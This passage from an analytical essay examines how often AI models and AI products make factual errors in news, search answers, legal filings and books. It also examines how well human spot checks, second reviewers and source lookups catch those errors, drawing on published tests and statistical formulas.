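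Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, studied this problem for single documents, which they assembled from claims already labelled as supported by evidence or not. A simulated reviewer checked five claims at random and passed the document if all five were sound. Documents with two bad claims passed 22% of the time when they had ten claims in total and 88% of the time when they had 80. If half of all documents are faulty, a ten-claim document that passes has an 82% chance of being sound, but an 80-claim document has only a 53% chance, so an editor learns almost nothing from the check on the longer document. Real reviewers, unlike the simulated one, sometimes misjudge claims. However, an experienced editor would look first at the claims that seemed doubtful and might do better than a random sample.

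A better model can even lower the detection rate when reviewers work as before. The same thing can happen in factory inspection. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page from the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes inspectors who test 52 items from each large batch and accept the batch if they find three or fewer defects. Otherwise they inspect all of it and replace the bad items. When 12% of incoming items are defective, most batches get a full inspection, so only 1.4% of outgoing items are defective. If the incoming rate falls to 6%, most batches pass on the sample alone, and the outgoing rate rises to 3.7%.

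If a newsroom spot-checks its AI summaries and rereads the whole batch only after finding several mistakes, a moderately good model may lead to more published errors than a bad one, because its drafts seldom trigger the full reread. A very good model still leads to fewer than either, since the share of published summaries with errors cannot exceed the share of drafts with errors.

### Errors added after the check

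In January 2025, iPhone users read in Apple's AI summaries of BBC news alerts that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, which would not begin for hours. *The AI wars have begun with Apple vs the BBC* (McNally, 2025) quotes the BBC's complaint that some of the summaries completely contradicted its stories. The BBC's editors could not have caught the darts error, however carefully they checked their stories.

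Google has caused similar trouble with Discover, its news feed on Android phones. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Discover put the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a PCMag article that reported the opposite. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* describes an Ars Technica headline that warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. Google's AI changed it to "Steam Machine price revealed". Google says these titles describe topics that several outlets have covered, and Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) reports that the company plans to keep them. The titles look much like ordinary headlines, so readers may blame the publisher for the errors.

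Suppose such errors affect one claim in 200, so that *s* is 0.5%. With the old model, the newsroom then publishes 300 wrong claims instead of 200. The new model reduces the total to 200, a cut of a third rather than a half. Even a perfect model would leave 100. Because the added errors also grow with volume, a smaller increase in output, 50%, is now enough to cancel the new model's benefit.

Not all of these errors count against the view that safety depends mainly on the model. Apple and Google both used AI to write the faulty text, so better models might have reduced *s* as well as *e*. Moving the check to the final version can also help. If reviewers who catch 80% of errors checked that version, including the headline, the old model's total would be 220 instead of 300. A publisher can do this for headlines it writes, but not for those Google generates.

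AI editing tools are another possible source of late errors. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes simulated editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including coding and music notation. After 20 interactions, three leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, so an editor who asks an AI tool to tidy an approved article should read the result again, even if most of it is unchanged.

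### What the model error rate depends on

Kale's tests showed that a model's *e* depends on whether search is on. It also varies a great deal with the task. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models from late 2025 difficult questions from four fields and followed each answer with two more questions. They told the models to cite sources, then checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. The table gives the percentage that failed for two Claude models, the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. For coding, it gives the percentage of whole answers that contained an invented software package, function or similar error.

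| Field | Haiku, no search | Opus, no search | Opus with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 67.1 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 92.9 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 95.7 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 62.5 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

How much a better model helps, compared with better sources, depends on the kind of work. On research questions, giving Opus a search tool helped far more than replacing Haiku with Opus. In law, switching models helped more. In coding, search did not help Opus.

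These figures are probably higher than the share of false claims, because they measure grounding, and a claim can be true even if its citation is bad. They also come from a test designed to be hard. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family had error rates of around 1% without web access.

Instructions and settings also affect the error rate. Every prompt in the test asked for citations, and Fan and colleagues found that models were especially prone to error when they tried to give detailed claims with sources. A request to restate one supplied article in two sentences would probably produce a different error rate. GPT-5.2's failure rate on the legal questions was 46.4% with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 25.7% with reasoning set to high. A low *e* is therefore partly due to the people and software that decide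 how the model runs and what it has to work with.

### Two checks in a row

Suppose the newsroom with the old model hires a second reviewer, who also catches 80% of errors. The first reviewer misses 200 of the 1,000 wrong claims. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, he catches 160 of those 200, leaving 40, or 4% of the original errors. But if both miss the same items, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated reference book, the second reviewer catches none of them, and the newsroom still publishes all 200, or 20%.

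Engineers who study human error in nuclear power stations have a scale for the cases in between. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, describe the method, which comes from a 1983 handbook. Let *k* be the share of errors that the second person would miss if the two were independent. Once the first person has missed an error, the chance that the second also misses it is

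*k* + *a*(1 − *k*),

where *a* is the degree of dependence. The handbook sets *a* at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. For two reviewers who each miss 20%, these values leave 4%, 4.8%, 6.3%, 12% and 20% of the errors. At the second-highest level, the newsroom still publishes 120 wrong claims, three times as many as with independent reviewers.

The handbook gave no documented basis for its five values. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates of *a*, based on students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and operating a reactor is quite different from checking facts. Still, the estimates don't support the habit of multiplying two miss rates as if misses were normally independent.

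If one reviewer specializes in figures and the other in quotations, each may catch what the other misses, and together they can leave less than the 4% of errors expected if their misses were independent. This is a reason to give the second reviewer a different job from the first.

Some evidence supports McDermid and colleagues' warning that AI checkers may share blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies pick the better of two answers, and found that the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models overlap more. So better models may lower *e* but make a second AI check less useful.

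Adding reviewers can also change how people behave. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra security forces could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, listed Sagan's three reasons as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation, and found support for two of them in a simulation. In a newsroom, this would mean reviewers miss the same things, each leaves the work to the others, or managers publish more because they feel protected. Shirking alone can undo the benefit of a second reviewer. If two independent reviewers each catch only 55% of errors because they count on each other, together they miss about 20%, the same as one careful reviewer who catches 80%.

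### Weighting errors by severity

On the same day as the darts error, Apple's summaries included a false claim about the private life of the tennis player Rafael Nadal. The formula counts each error as one wrong claim, although most people would consider the one about Nadal much worse.

The number of errors counted depends on which ones reviewers consider too trivial to include. *One note in three* (2026) examines AI tools that write up medical appointments, whose errors range from wrong doses to text under the wrong heading. In one sample, a strict panel, told to reject a reported error if the note was at all defensible, upheld 4.3% of the reports of misplaced text, while a lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

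One remedy is to weight each error by its severity and add up the weights instead of counting errors. Suppose that of the old model's 1,000 wrong claims, 990 are wrong dates and ten are defamatory (they damage somebody's reputation), and that the editor considers one defamatory claim as bad as 500 wrong dates. If reviewers catch 80% of each kind, the newsroom publishes 198 wrong dates and two defamatory claims, for a weighted total of 1,198. If they then spend less time on dates and more on accusations, they might catch 70% of the wrong dates and 90% of the defamatory claims. The newsroom would then publish 297 wrong dates and one defamatory claim, for a weighted total of 797, which is a third lower even though the number of errors is almost 50% higher.

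A new model can have the opposite effect. For example, one might make half as many errors overall but more defamatory ones, so that after review the newsroom publishes 97 wrong dates and three defamatory claims. The count would fall from 200 to 100, but the weighted total would rise from 1,198 to 1,597. The weight of 500 is only this editor's judgment, but she doesn't need an exact figure to choose between the two models. The new one does more harm if a defamatory claim is worse than 101 wrong dates.

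## What better models have changed so far

The ideal way to measure the effect of a better model is to test the same product twice, changing only the model. Only the companies can do this for products such as Google Search and ChatGPT. Outsiders have to test the public version on two different dates, and the company may also have changed the search software or the instructions in between. Two large tests of this kind, one on news questions and one on Google's AI answers, both found fewer errors the second time. They also found that answers can become more accurate without becoming easier to trace to a source.

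### Questions about the news

In February 2025 the BBC published a test of four AI assistants: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. It found significant problems in just over half of their answers to questions about the news. The BBC then ran a larger test with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

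The broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free version of each assistant in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists judged each answer's accuracy, sources and context. They also checked whether the answer presented opinions as facts, or attributed opinions to the broadcaster that were not in its reporting. They judged 2,709 answers to the shared questions. Some broadcasters added local questions, which brought the total to about 3,100 answers.

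Forty-five percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing link or a link that did not support the claim, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), overstates the finding by giving 45% as the rate of misrepresentation, because that figure includes accurate answers with poor or missing sources. The judges had a stake in the result, since they worked for broadcasters that are pressing AI companies to treat their journalism better.

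| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The assistants differed mainly in their sourcing. Their accuracy was similar, with major problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers. Gemini wrote a quarter of the answers but had more than half of the serious sourcing problems. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34% instead of 45%.

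The rate of significant problems also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, it was 9% for answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 47% for answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing as the story developed.

Some of the mistakes came from old sources. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. A search tool that favoured recent pages might have prevented this, and so might a model that took the article's date into account. Better search would hardly have helped in another case, where Copilot had the right information and still gave the wrong answer. When asked in May 2025 who the pope was, it named Francis and added that he had died on April 21.

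The BBC's first test used answers from December 2024. Between that test and the later one, the share of answers in the BBC's own data with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. If we treat the answers as random samples, chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop. Accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The clearest drops were in answers with too little context, from 22% to 13%, and answers that confused opinion with fact, from 12% to 3%.

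It is hard to say how much of this came from better models. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, and its sourcing improved but its accuracy did not, which suggests that OpenAI improved the product around the model. The evidence is thin, because the second round included only about 60 BBC answers per assistant and companies sometimes update a model without renaming it. The BBC also used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. If the free versions were worse, the comparison understates the improvement.

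Gemini changed in the opposite way. Its accuracy problems in the BBC data fell from 46% to 25%, while its serious sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. The number of BBC answers without any direct link fell from 25 in the first round, most of them from Gemini, to one in the second. So Gemini had apparently begun to supply links, but many were bad.

The share of questions the assistants refused to answer also fell, from 3% in the first BBC test to 0.5% in the international one. The EBU cites similar results from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in whose tests chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. The rate at which they gave false information nearly doubled over that year. NewsGuard attributes part of this increase to the chatbots' willingness to answer everything, so a newer assistant can have more knowledge and still give users more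 false information.

In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis. OpenAI and Google have since replaced their models from this test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the percentages apply to the assistants of mid-2025.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, at the top of many search results pages. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to measure how often these answers are right. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the most complex answers, and repeated them in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. The Times article, which also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

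Errors therefore fell from 15% to 9%. But Oumi also checked whether the linked sources supported everything in the answer. Among correct answers, the share without full support rose from 37% to 56%. As a result, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% in October to about 40% in February.

Oumi says it counts a whole answer as unsupported if even one claim in it lacks support, so longer answers fail more often. If each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with four claims has a 34% chance of including at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with eight has a 57% chance. If Gemini 3 wrote longer answers, that alone could produce a rise as large as the one Oumi found. Oumi also compared the answers with the particular passages that Google's links pointed to, so the missing support may sometimes have been elsewhere on the same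 page.

Oumi's test for correctness was lenient because it covered only the question asked. An answer could give the right year for a museum's opening, add a false detail about the building, and still count as correct.

Readers have more trouble checking unsupported claims, and no editor checks Google's answers before readers see them. If the answers improve but their links get worse, readers may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, as the reviewers in the newsroom example did when they relaxed.

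### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that contains wrong answers, and do not reflect what people search for. Other critics questioned whether an AI grader could be trusted to mark an AI's work.

Oumi used one AI model to judge whether answers were correct and another, which it built itself, to judge whether the sources supported them. Oumi's post identifies the first model as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. People checked the support grader's judgments on 25 accurate answers and found that it never made one kind of mistake and made the other about 3% of the time. That is encouraging, but 25 answers are too few to show how the grader performs on unusual cases.

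A grader that is wrong at a steady rate distorts the level of errors more than the trend. Suppose it marks 3% of correct answers as wrong and never passes a wrong one. A measured error rate of 15% would then mean a true rate of about 12%, and a measured 9% would mean about 6%. The improvement between the rounds would still be real, and errors would have fallen by about half rather than the measured 40%.

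Mistakes in the answer key have the same effect, and SimpleQA has some. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google cleaned up the test. Removing repetitive questions and balancing the topics left 1,218 questions, and the researchers then dropped 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is more than the 9% of Google's answers that Oumi marked wrong in February. The rate in the full test is probably lower, because the researchers had favoured questions that several models got wrong, and a faulty answer key makes a question look hard for every model.

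Oumi replied that Gemini models score about the same on the original test and on Google's cleaned version, to within about 3%. But the scores are similar partly because two changes to the test offset each other, which weakens the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 54.0 to 58.4 as Haas and colleagues corrected the test, then fell to 55.6 when they discarded the easiest of the remaining questions to keep the test challenging.

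So the true accuracy of AI Overviews on these questions was probably somewhat higher than 91%, and Google's objections give little reason to doubt that accuracy had improved. It is less certain that the new model caused the improvement, because Google may have changed other parts of its search system during those four months.

### Where the figure of 28% comes from

The Times also reported that Google's own analysis had found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time. Landymore, in *Analysis Finds That Google's AI Overviews Are Providing Misinformation*, called this an internal analysis and considered it as damning as Oumi's results. But Google seems to have published the figure months earlier. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned version of the test, which leaves 27.9%.

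Haas and colleagues designed that version for models without search or any other tool, and Google DeepMind lists it as a test of the knowledge stored in the model. The Times did not name the test, so the match is an inference, but it fits Google's reply that Overviews are more accurate than Gemini alone because they draw on search results. The 28% was therefore almost certainly measured with search off. It may include some questions that the model declined to answer, since the test grades those separately from wrong answers.

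Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 28% of hard questions by itself, while AI Overviews using Gemini 3 failed on 9%, which suggests how much the product adds to the model. The comparison is rough because the sets of questions were different and, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the Overviews probably ran on Flash, a less capable version of Gemini 3. Still, Kale's more controlled experiment with GPT-5 gave a similar result. In both cases, search removed more than half of the errors, a larger reduction than Overviews achieved between October and February, when Google changed the model.

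### Why the model still matters when search is on

Even with a search engine, the accuracy of an answer depends on the model, which must choose the queries, judge which pages are reliable and combine what it finds. In one question from Google DeepMind's search test, the model must add the birth years of three boxers, whom it must first identify from their Olympic records. If it gets one boxer wrong, the sum will be wrong, even if the search engine returns every page it needs.

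Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro the same search tool for this test, and the newer model made 55% fewer errors. Since the tool was the same, the improvement must come from the model. On a separate set of trivia questions without search, the newer model made 35% fewer errors. The exact difference between the two reductions means little, because the tests contain different questions and Google was measuring its own models. But the search result contradicts the idea that a search tool makes differences between models unimportant.

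Search also exposes a model to whatever is on the web. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating contest and ranked himself first. A day later Google listed him first among tech journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, and cited his victory. A model better at checking sources might have detected that only one page mentioned the contest. Google could also guard against this in its ranking software. It says that its ranking blocks the overwhelming majority of spam and that most such examples involve unrealistic searches.

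### Results for newer models

Without search, even very capable models still give many wrong answers to hard questions. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of its most powerful line, on difficult questions written by people. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, the model answered 60.1% correctly, said it was unsure about 12.9%, and got the other 27% wrong. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 41% correctly. This is a big improvement in knowledge, but a newspaper would still have to check everything from a source that was wrong about a quarter of the time.

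OpenAI mostly reports relative improvements. *Public evidence library*, a site that collects claims about AI and the evidence for them, records the company's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer on conversations in which users had reported a factual error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares the company's newest flagship model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same kind of conversation. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. The gain was largest when the models had little time to reason.

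OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially error-prone, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. Selecting conversations this way can also bias a comparison between models. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, but not the same 5%. If they are tested only on questions that the older model got wrong, the newer one will get about 95% right and look far better, although the two are equally accurate. If GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some of the answers that users reported, the comparison favours Astra in the same way. Astra may well be more accurate, but a random sample of conversations would be better evidence.

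The developers' results and the outside tests all suggest that newer models make fewer errors on a given set of questions. They are much less informative about how many errors people actually encounter.

### Millions of wrong answers an hour

Several news outlets estimated the number of wrong answers by multiplying Oumi's error rate by the number of Google searches, which is more than five trillion a year. TechSpot estimated more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) assumed that Overviews appear on half of all searches and estimated 616 million a day, or about 26 million an hour. That assumption accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

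Both estimates also rest on the very doubtful assumption that Google is wrong as often on ordinary searches as it was on Oumi's questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, explains that OpenAI built it to be hard for the leading models of the time, which scored below 50%. The Decoder points out that a question could go into the test only if at least one AI model had failed on it. Some topics are also much more common in the test than in ordinary searches. Haas and colleagues counted 119 questions, about one in 36, on when particular Colombian municipalities were founded.

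So Google is right that the test does not represent ordinary searches, but Google's own tests do not represent them either. SimpleQA Verified keeps the hardest of the cleaned-up questions. The trivia questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* started from topics that many users care about, but the researchers then removed the questions that models found easy. Such tests are good for comparing how much two models know, because a question that every model answers correctly does not help with that comparison. Measuring the error rate for ordinary searches requires keeping the easy questions.

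If the true rate were 2% and Overviews appeared on half of searches, there would be about 5.7 million wrong answers an hour, which is about a tenth of TechSpot's figure but still very large. Some kinds of ordinary search may also be no easier than SimpleQA, whose questions have settled answers. In late 2025, a man in Toronto asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered in an Overview that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a news story about it. The BBC and EBU results also suggest that questions about changing events are harder than they sound.

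Even with the right error rate, a count of wrong answers would not show whether Google's answers are getting better. The drop in the error rate from 15% to 9% would leave the number of wrong answers unchanged if Google showed Overviews on two thirds more searches. The count also ignores what people would have read otherwise. A mistaken Overview leaves someone worse off only if they would have read something accurate instead, and The Decoder notes that the study did not compare Overviews with ordinary search results, which also contain errors.

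### Invented citations in courts and journals

Fabricated citations are another form of the same problem. A language model can name a court case that doesn't exist and give it a plausible date and page number. Some lawyers have filed court documents containing these citations, and invented references have also appeared in scientific papers. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving fabricated citations. The total in such a database can rise even if models aren't getting worse and people haven't stopped checking.

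An invented citation enters the database only if somebody used AI to write the document, the model made the citation up, the author missed it, and a judge or an opponent noticed it. Suppose that in one year lawyers draft 10,000 filings with AI, that 5% of the drafts contain an invented case, and that lawyers catch 80% of those before filing. A hundred faulty documents reach the courts, and if judges and opponents notice half, the database gains 50 entries. The next year lawyers draft 40,000 filings with a better model, and only 2.5% of the drafts contain an invented case. Lawyers again catch 80% of those, so 200 faulty documents reach the courts. Judges and opponents are now more alert and notice three quarters, which adds 150 entries. The yearly total has tripled, even though the model invents cases in half as large a share of drafts.

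With different numbers, the same tripling could mean that lawyers had become careless. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many filings used AI, and lawyers do not always say. The researcher could instead take a random sample of filings from each of two years and look up every citation. That would give the share of filings with an invented case in each year, but it would not show whether a change came from better models or better checking. Such a study is easier for scientific papers, because journals publish their reference lists and anyone can draw a sample, but it would miss invented references that reviewers caught before publication.

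Direct tests of models show the model's part in this more clearly. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, a larger model and a search tool each lowered the failure rate, but a lawyer who filed the resulting answers unread would still have taken a serious risk.

Lawyers and journals can catch most wholly invented citations without waiting for a better model. A lawyer can look up each case in a legal database, and a journal can use software to search for each reference in an index of published work. These checks work whichever model or person made up the citation. They can wrongly flag a real article if the index is incomplete or the citation has the wrong page number. But they are quicker than judging whether an argument is sound, so an invented case in a court filing is stronger evidence that somebody skipped a check than that the lawyer chose a bad model.

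Other faults get past this check. In the EBU study, Perplexity attributed a quotation to Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite trade union, and linked to a real BBC article about the Birmingham bin strike. The article quoted her on the same subject, but Perplexity had changed her words. Somebody had to open the article and compare the two sentences to find the change. Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

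## What checking before publication can establish

Checking a quotation against its source takes a few minutes, but many people can work on a text without anyone doing it. In May 2026 the media entrepreneur Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people believe. A week later the New York Times reported on its front page that the book contained quotations made up by AI. By Rosenbaum's account in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (2026), the book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and 26 of its quotations were faulty. *Steven Rosenbaum* (Harbinger, 2026), the notes to a podcast interview with him, says that about 20 fabricated quotations got past some 30 people. The lower count may leave out real quotations that the book credited to the wrong source.

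### What the editors checked

Rosenbaum used AI tools to organize research, summarize documents and refine his language, and he disclosed this in the acknowledgments. He writes that editors and proofreaders asked questions and challenged citations. Links that led nowhere, false DOI numbers (the codes that identify academic papers) and quotations with no source were easy to catch, but the errors that survived "read cleanly".

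This is what one would expect from editing. An editor who is improving prose looks for unclear or clumsy sentences, and a language model writes few of those. A fabricated quotation can read well, so somebody has to look for the words in the source to catch it. The 4,000 changes show how much the editors reworked the text, but not how many quotations anyone looked up. If each of the five rounds had independently caught half of the remaining bad quotations, about 3% would have survived, so the manuscript would have had to start with more than 800. It is far more likely that no round compared the quotations with their sources.

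The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes several of the quotations. Rosenbaum attributed one passage, which compares a language model to a mirror, to the technology journalist Kara Swisher, who says she never said it. He attributed two others to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who says they aren't in it and are also wrong. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say the words Rosenbaum quoted, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book he cited. A quotation from Lee McIntyre, who writes about a "post-truth" world, began with his words but continued with words he had not used.

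McIntyre told the paper that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged agreed with his work. An editor who knew that work well might therefore have approved the false half as something he would say. Expertise helps an editor judge whether a claim is plausible, but language models are good at producing plausible claims, so an editor can confirm the wording only by checking it against the source.

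A check on wording must also come after the last AI edit to protect readers. Rosenbaum believes that AI tools altered some of the quotations during 15 months of editing. If he is right, an editor could have checked a quotation correctly in one round and still seen a false version in print.

A modest spot check would probably have exposed the problem. The book has more than 400 citations. For a rough estimate, suppose the 26 bad quotations were scattered among 400 cited passages. A check of five random passages would have had a 71% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 20 passages the chance falls to 25%, and with 40 it falls to 6%. At five minutes each, 40 lookups take an afternoon. They would typically have found only two or three of the bad quotations, but that would have been enough reason to check the rest.

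### What a pass is worth

A spot check is good at exposing a text with many errors and much worse at exposing a text with one or two. Bańka and Chudziak, whose simulated reviewer became less useful as documents grew, give a formula for this. A text has *n* claims, of which *f* are false or unsupported. A reviewer picks *b* claims at random and passes the text if all of them are sound. The chance that a flawed text passes is

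*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. If a text has 40 claims, two of them false, and the reviewer checks five, *q* is 76%.

An editor wants to know something slightly different, which is how likely a text is to be sound once it has passed. Bańka and Chudziak call this the "predictive value of pass". It depends on *q* and also on *p*, the share of texts that were sound before anyone checked them:

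predictive value of pass = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose that 200 drafts make 40 claims each, and that 100 of the drafts are sound while the other 100 contain two false claims each. All the sound drafts pass the check, but so do about 76 of the flawed ones, so a pass raises the editor's confidence that a draft is sound from 50% to 57% (100 of 176). If a better writing tool produced the drafts and 180 of the 200 were sound, about 15 of the 20 flawed drafts would still pass, and a pass would raise the editor's confidence from 90% to 92% (180 of 195).

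The table applies the formulas to drafts of different lengths. Each flawed draft has two false claims, and the reviewer checks five claims. The last column instead shows how many claims she would have to check to reach 90% confidence when half of the drafts are sound.

| Claims in the text | Flawed texts that pass | Value of a pass, half of drafts sound | Value of a pass, 90% of drafts sound | Checks needed for 90% confidence |
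|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 98% | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 94% | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 92% | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 91% | 53 |

A reviewer has to check 27 claims in a 40-claim text from the weaker tool to be justifiably as confident in it as in an unread draft from the better tool. This is good evidence that safety depends mainly on the model, at least where reviewers can only sample, because after a light check most of an editor's confidence still comes from the quality of the tool's drafts.

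An editor can know that 90% of an AI tool's drafts are sound only if somebody has checked earlier drafts in full. If a newsroom fully checks 100 randomly chosen drafts and finds 90 of them sound, the true share probably lies between about 83% and 94%. That estimate holds only for that kind of story and that version of the tool, so the newsroom has to check a new sample when the developer changes the model. The confidence that seems to come from the model therefore also depends on earlier checks.

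The confidence needed to publish depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak show that if publishing a sound text brings a gain of *V* and publishing a flawed one brings a loss of *L*, publication is worthwhile only when the predictive value of a pass is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 90%, which the better tool's 40-claim drafts reach but the weaker tool's do not. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the threshold is 95%, and the reviewer has to check 13 claims in each draft even with the better tool, and 31 with the weaker one.

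### Where the formula is too kind, and too harsh

Bańka and Chudziak ran their simulation on 1,000 texts for each setting, with 20 checks of each text, and the results closely matched the formula. The match was almost guaranteed because the simulated reviewer sampled at random and never misjudged a claim, as the formula assumes. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real drafts or editors, and the researchers acknowledge that they tested neither.

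The formula assumes two false claims however long the text is, which makes long texts look worse than they should. A model that makes mistakes at a steady rate will make more of them in a longer text, so a sample is more likely to include one than the formula implies. When Bańka and Chudziak set the number of false claims at a fifth of the total, the value of a pass fell only from 82% to 76% as the text grew from 10 to 80 claims.

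Another assumption, that half of all texts are sound whatever their length, has the opposite effect, because a long text has more chances to go wrong. If 5% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 60% of its 10-claim drafts will be free of errors but fewer than 2% of its 80-claim drafts. Finding five claims correct then gives no information about the other 75, and raises the chance that the whole draft is sound only from 1.7% to 2.1%. For long texts, an editor probably does better to estimate how many errors remain and look for the worst ones than to ask whether everything is right.

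Knowing where models tend to go wrong can save an editor most of the work. Suppose six of the 40 claims are quotations, including both false ones. A reviewer who looks up all six quotations will find both errors, while one who picks claims at random has to check 39 of the 40 to be certain of finding even one. Rosenbaum's editors didn't need to verify the whole book to catch the fabrications, because they were all of one kind.

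A reviewer who recognizes only 80% of the false claims she examines has a 4% chance of missing both false claims in a set of 40, even if she checks every claim. Experiments are needed to measure how often people miss errors in what they examine.

### Reviewers who have good advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua explains why a better AI model might make people worse at overseeing it. In his mathematical model, a person can accept the machine's advice without effort or make an effort to find out the truth. She makes the effort only if she doubts the advice enough.

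Suppose a reviewer checks a claim only when the chance of an error is above 10%. If the model is wrong 12% of the time, she checks everything and publishes no errors. If the error rate falls to 8%, she stops checking and publishes all of the model's errors. At 2% she publishes fewer, but still more than with the 12% model. Dell'Acqua finds a similar pattern, in which people decide best with a machine that is useless or perfect and worst with something in between. The useless machine does so well only because he assumes that effort always reveals the truth. He says that dropping this assumption would be more realistic, and that the most accurate machines would then give the best results.

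He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups: one had no AI, and the others received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. He told the recruiters who had AI how accurate it was. All the recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and only the other 32 counted. The figures below combine his average for the group without AI with his estimates of how much each AI changed it.

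| AI advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| Right over 99% of the time | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 50% more time on each application than those without AI, while recruiters with the 85% AI spent slightly less time than those without. Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI made its users less accurate than the weaker one, but the evidence is thin. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. On a ten-point scale that took account of recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's users led by about 0.2 points, a borderline statistically significant result.

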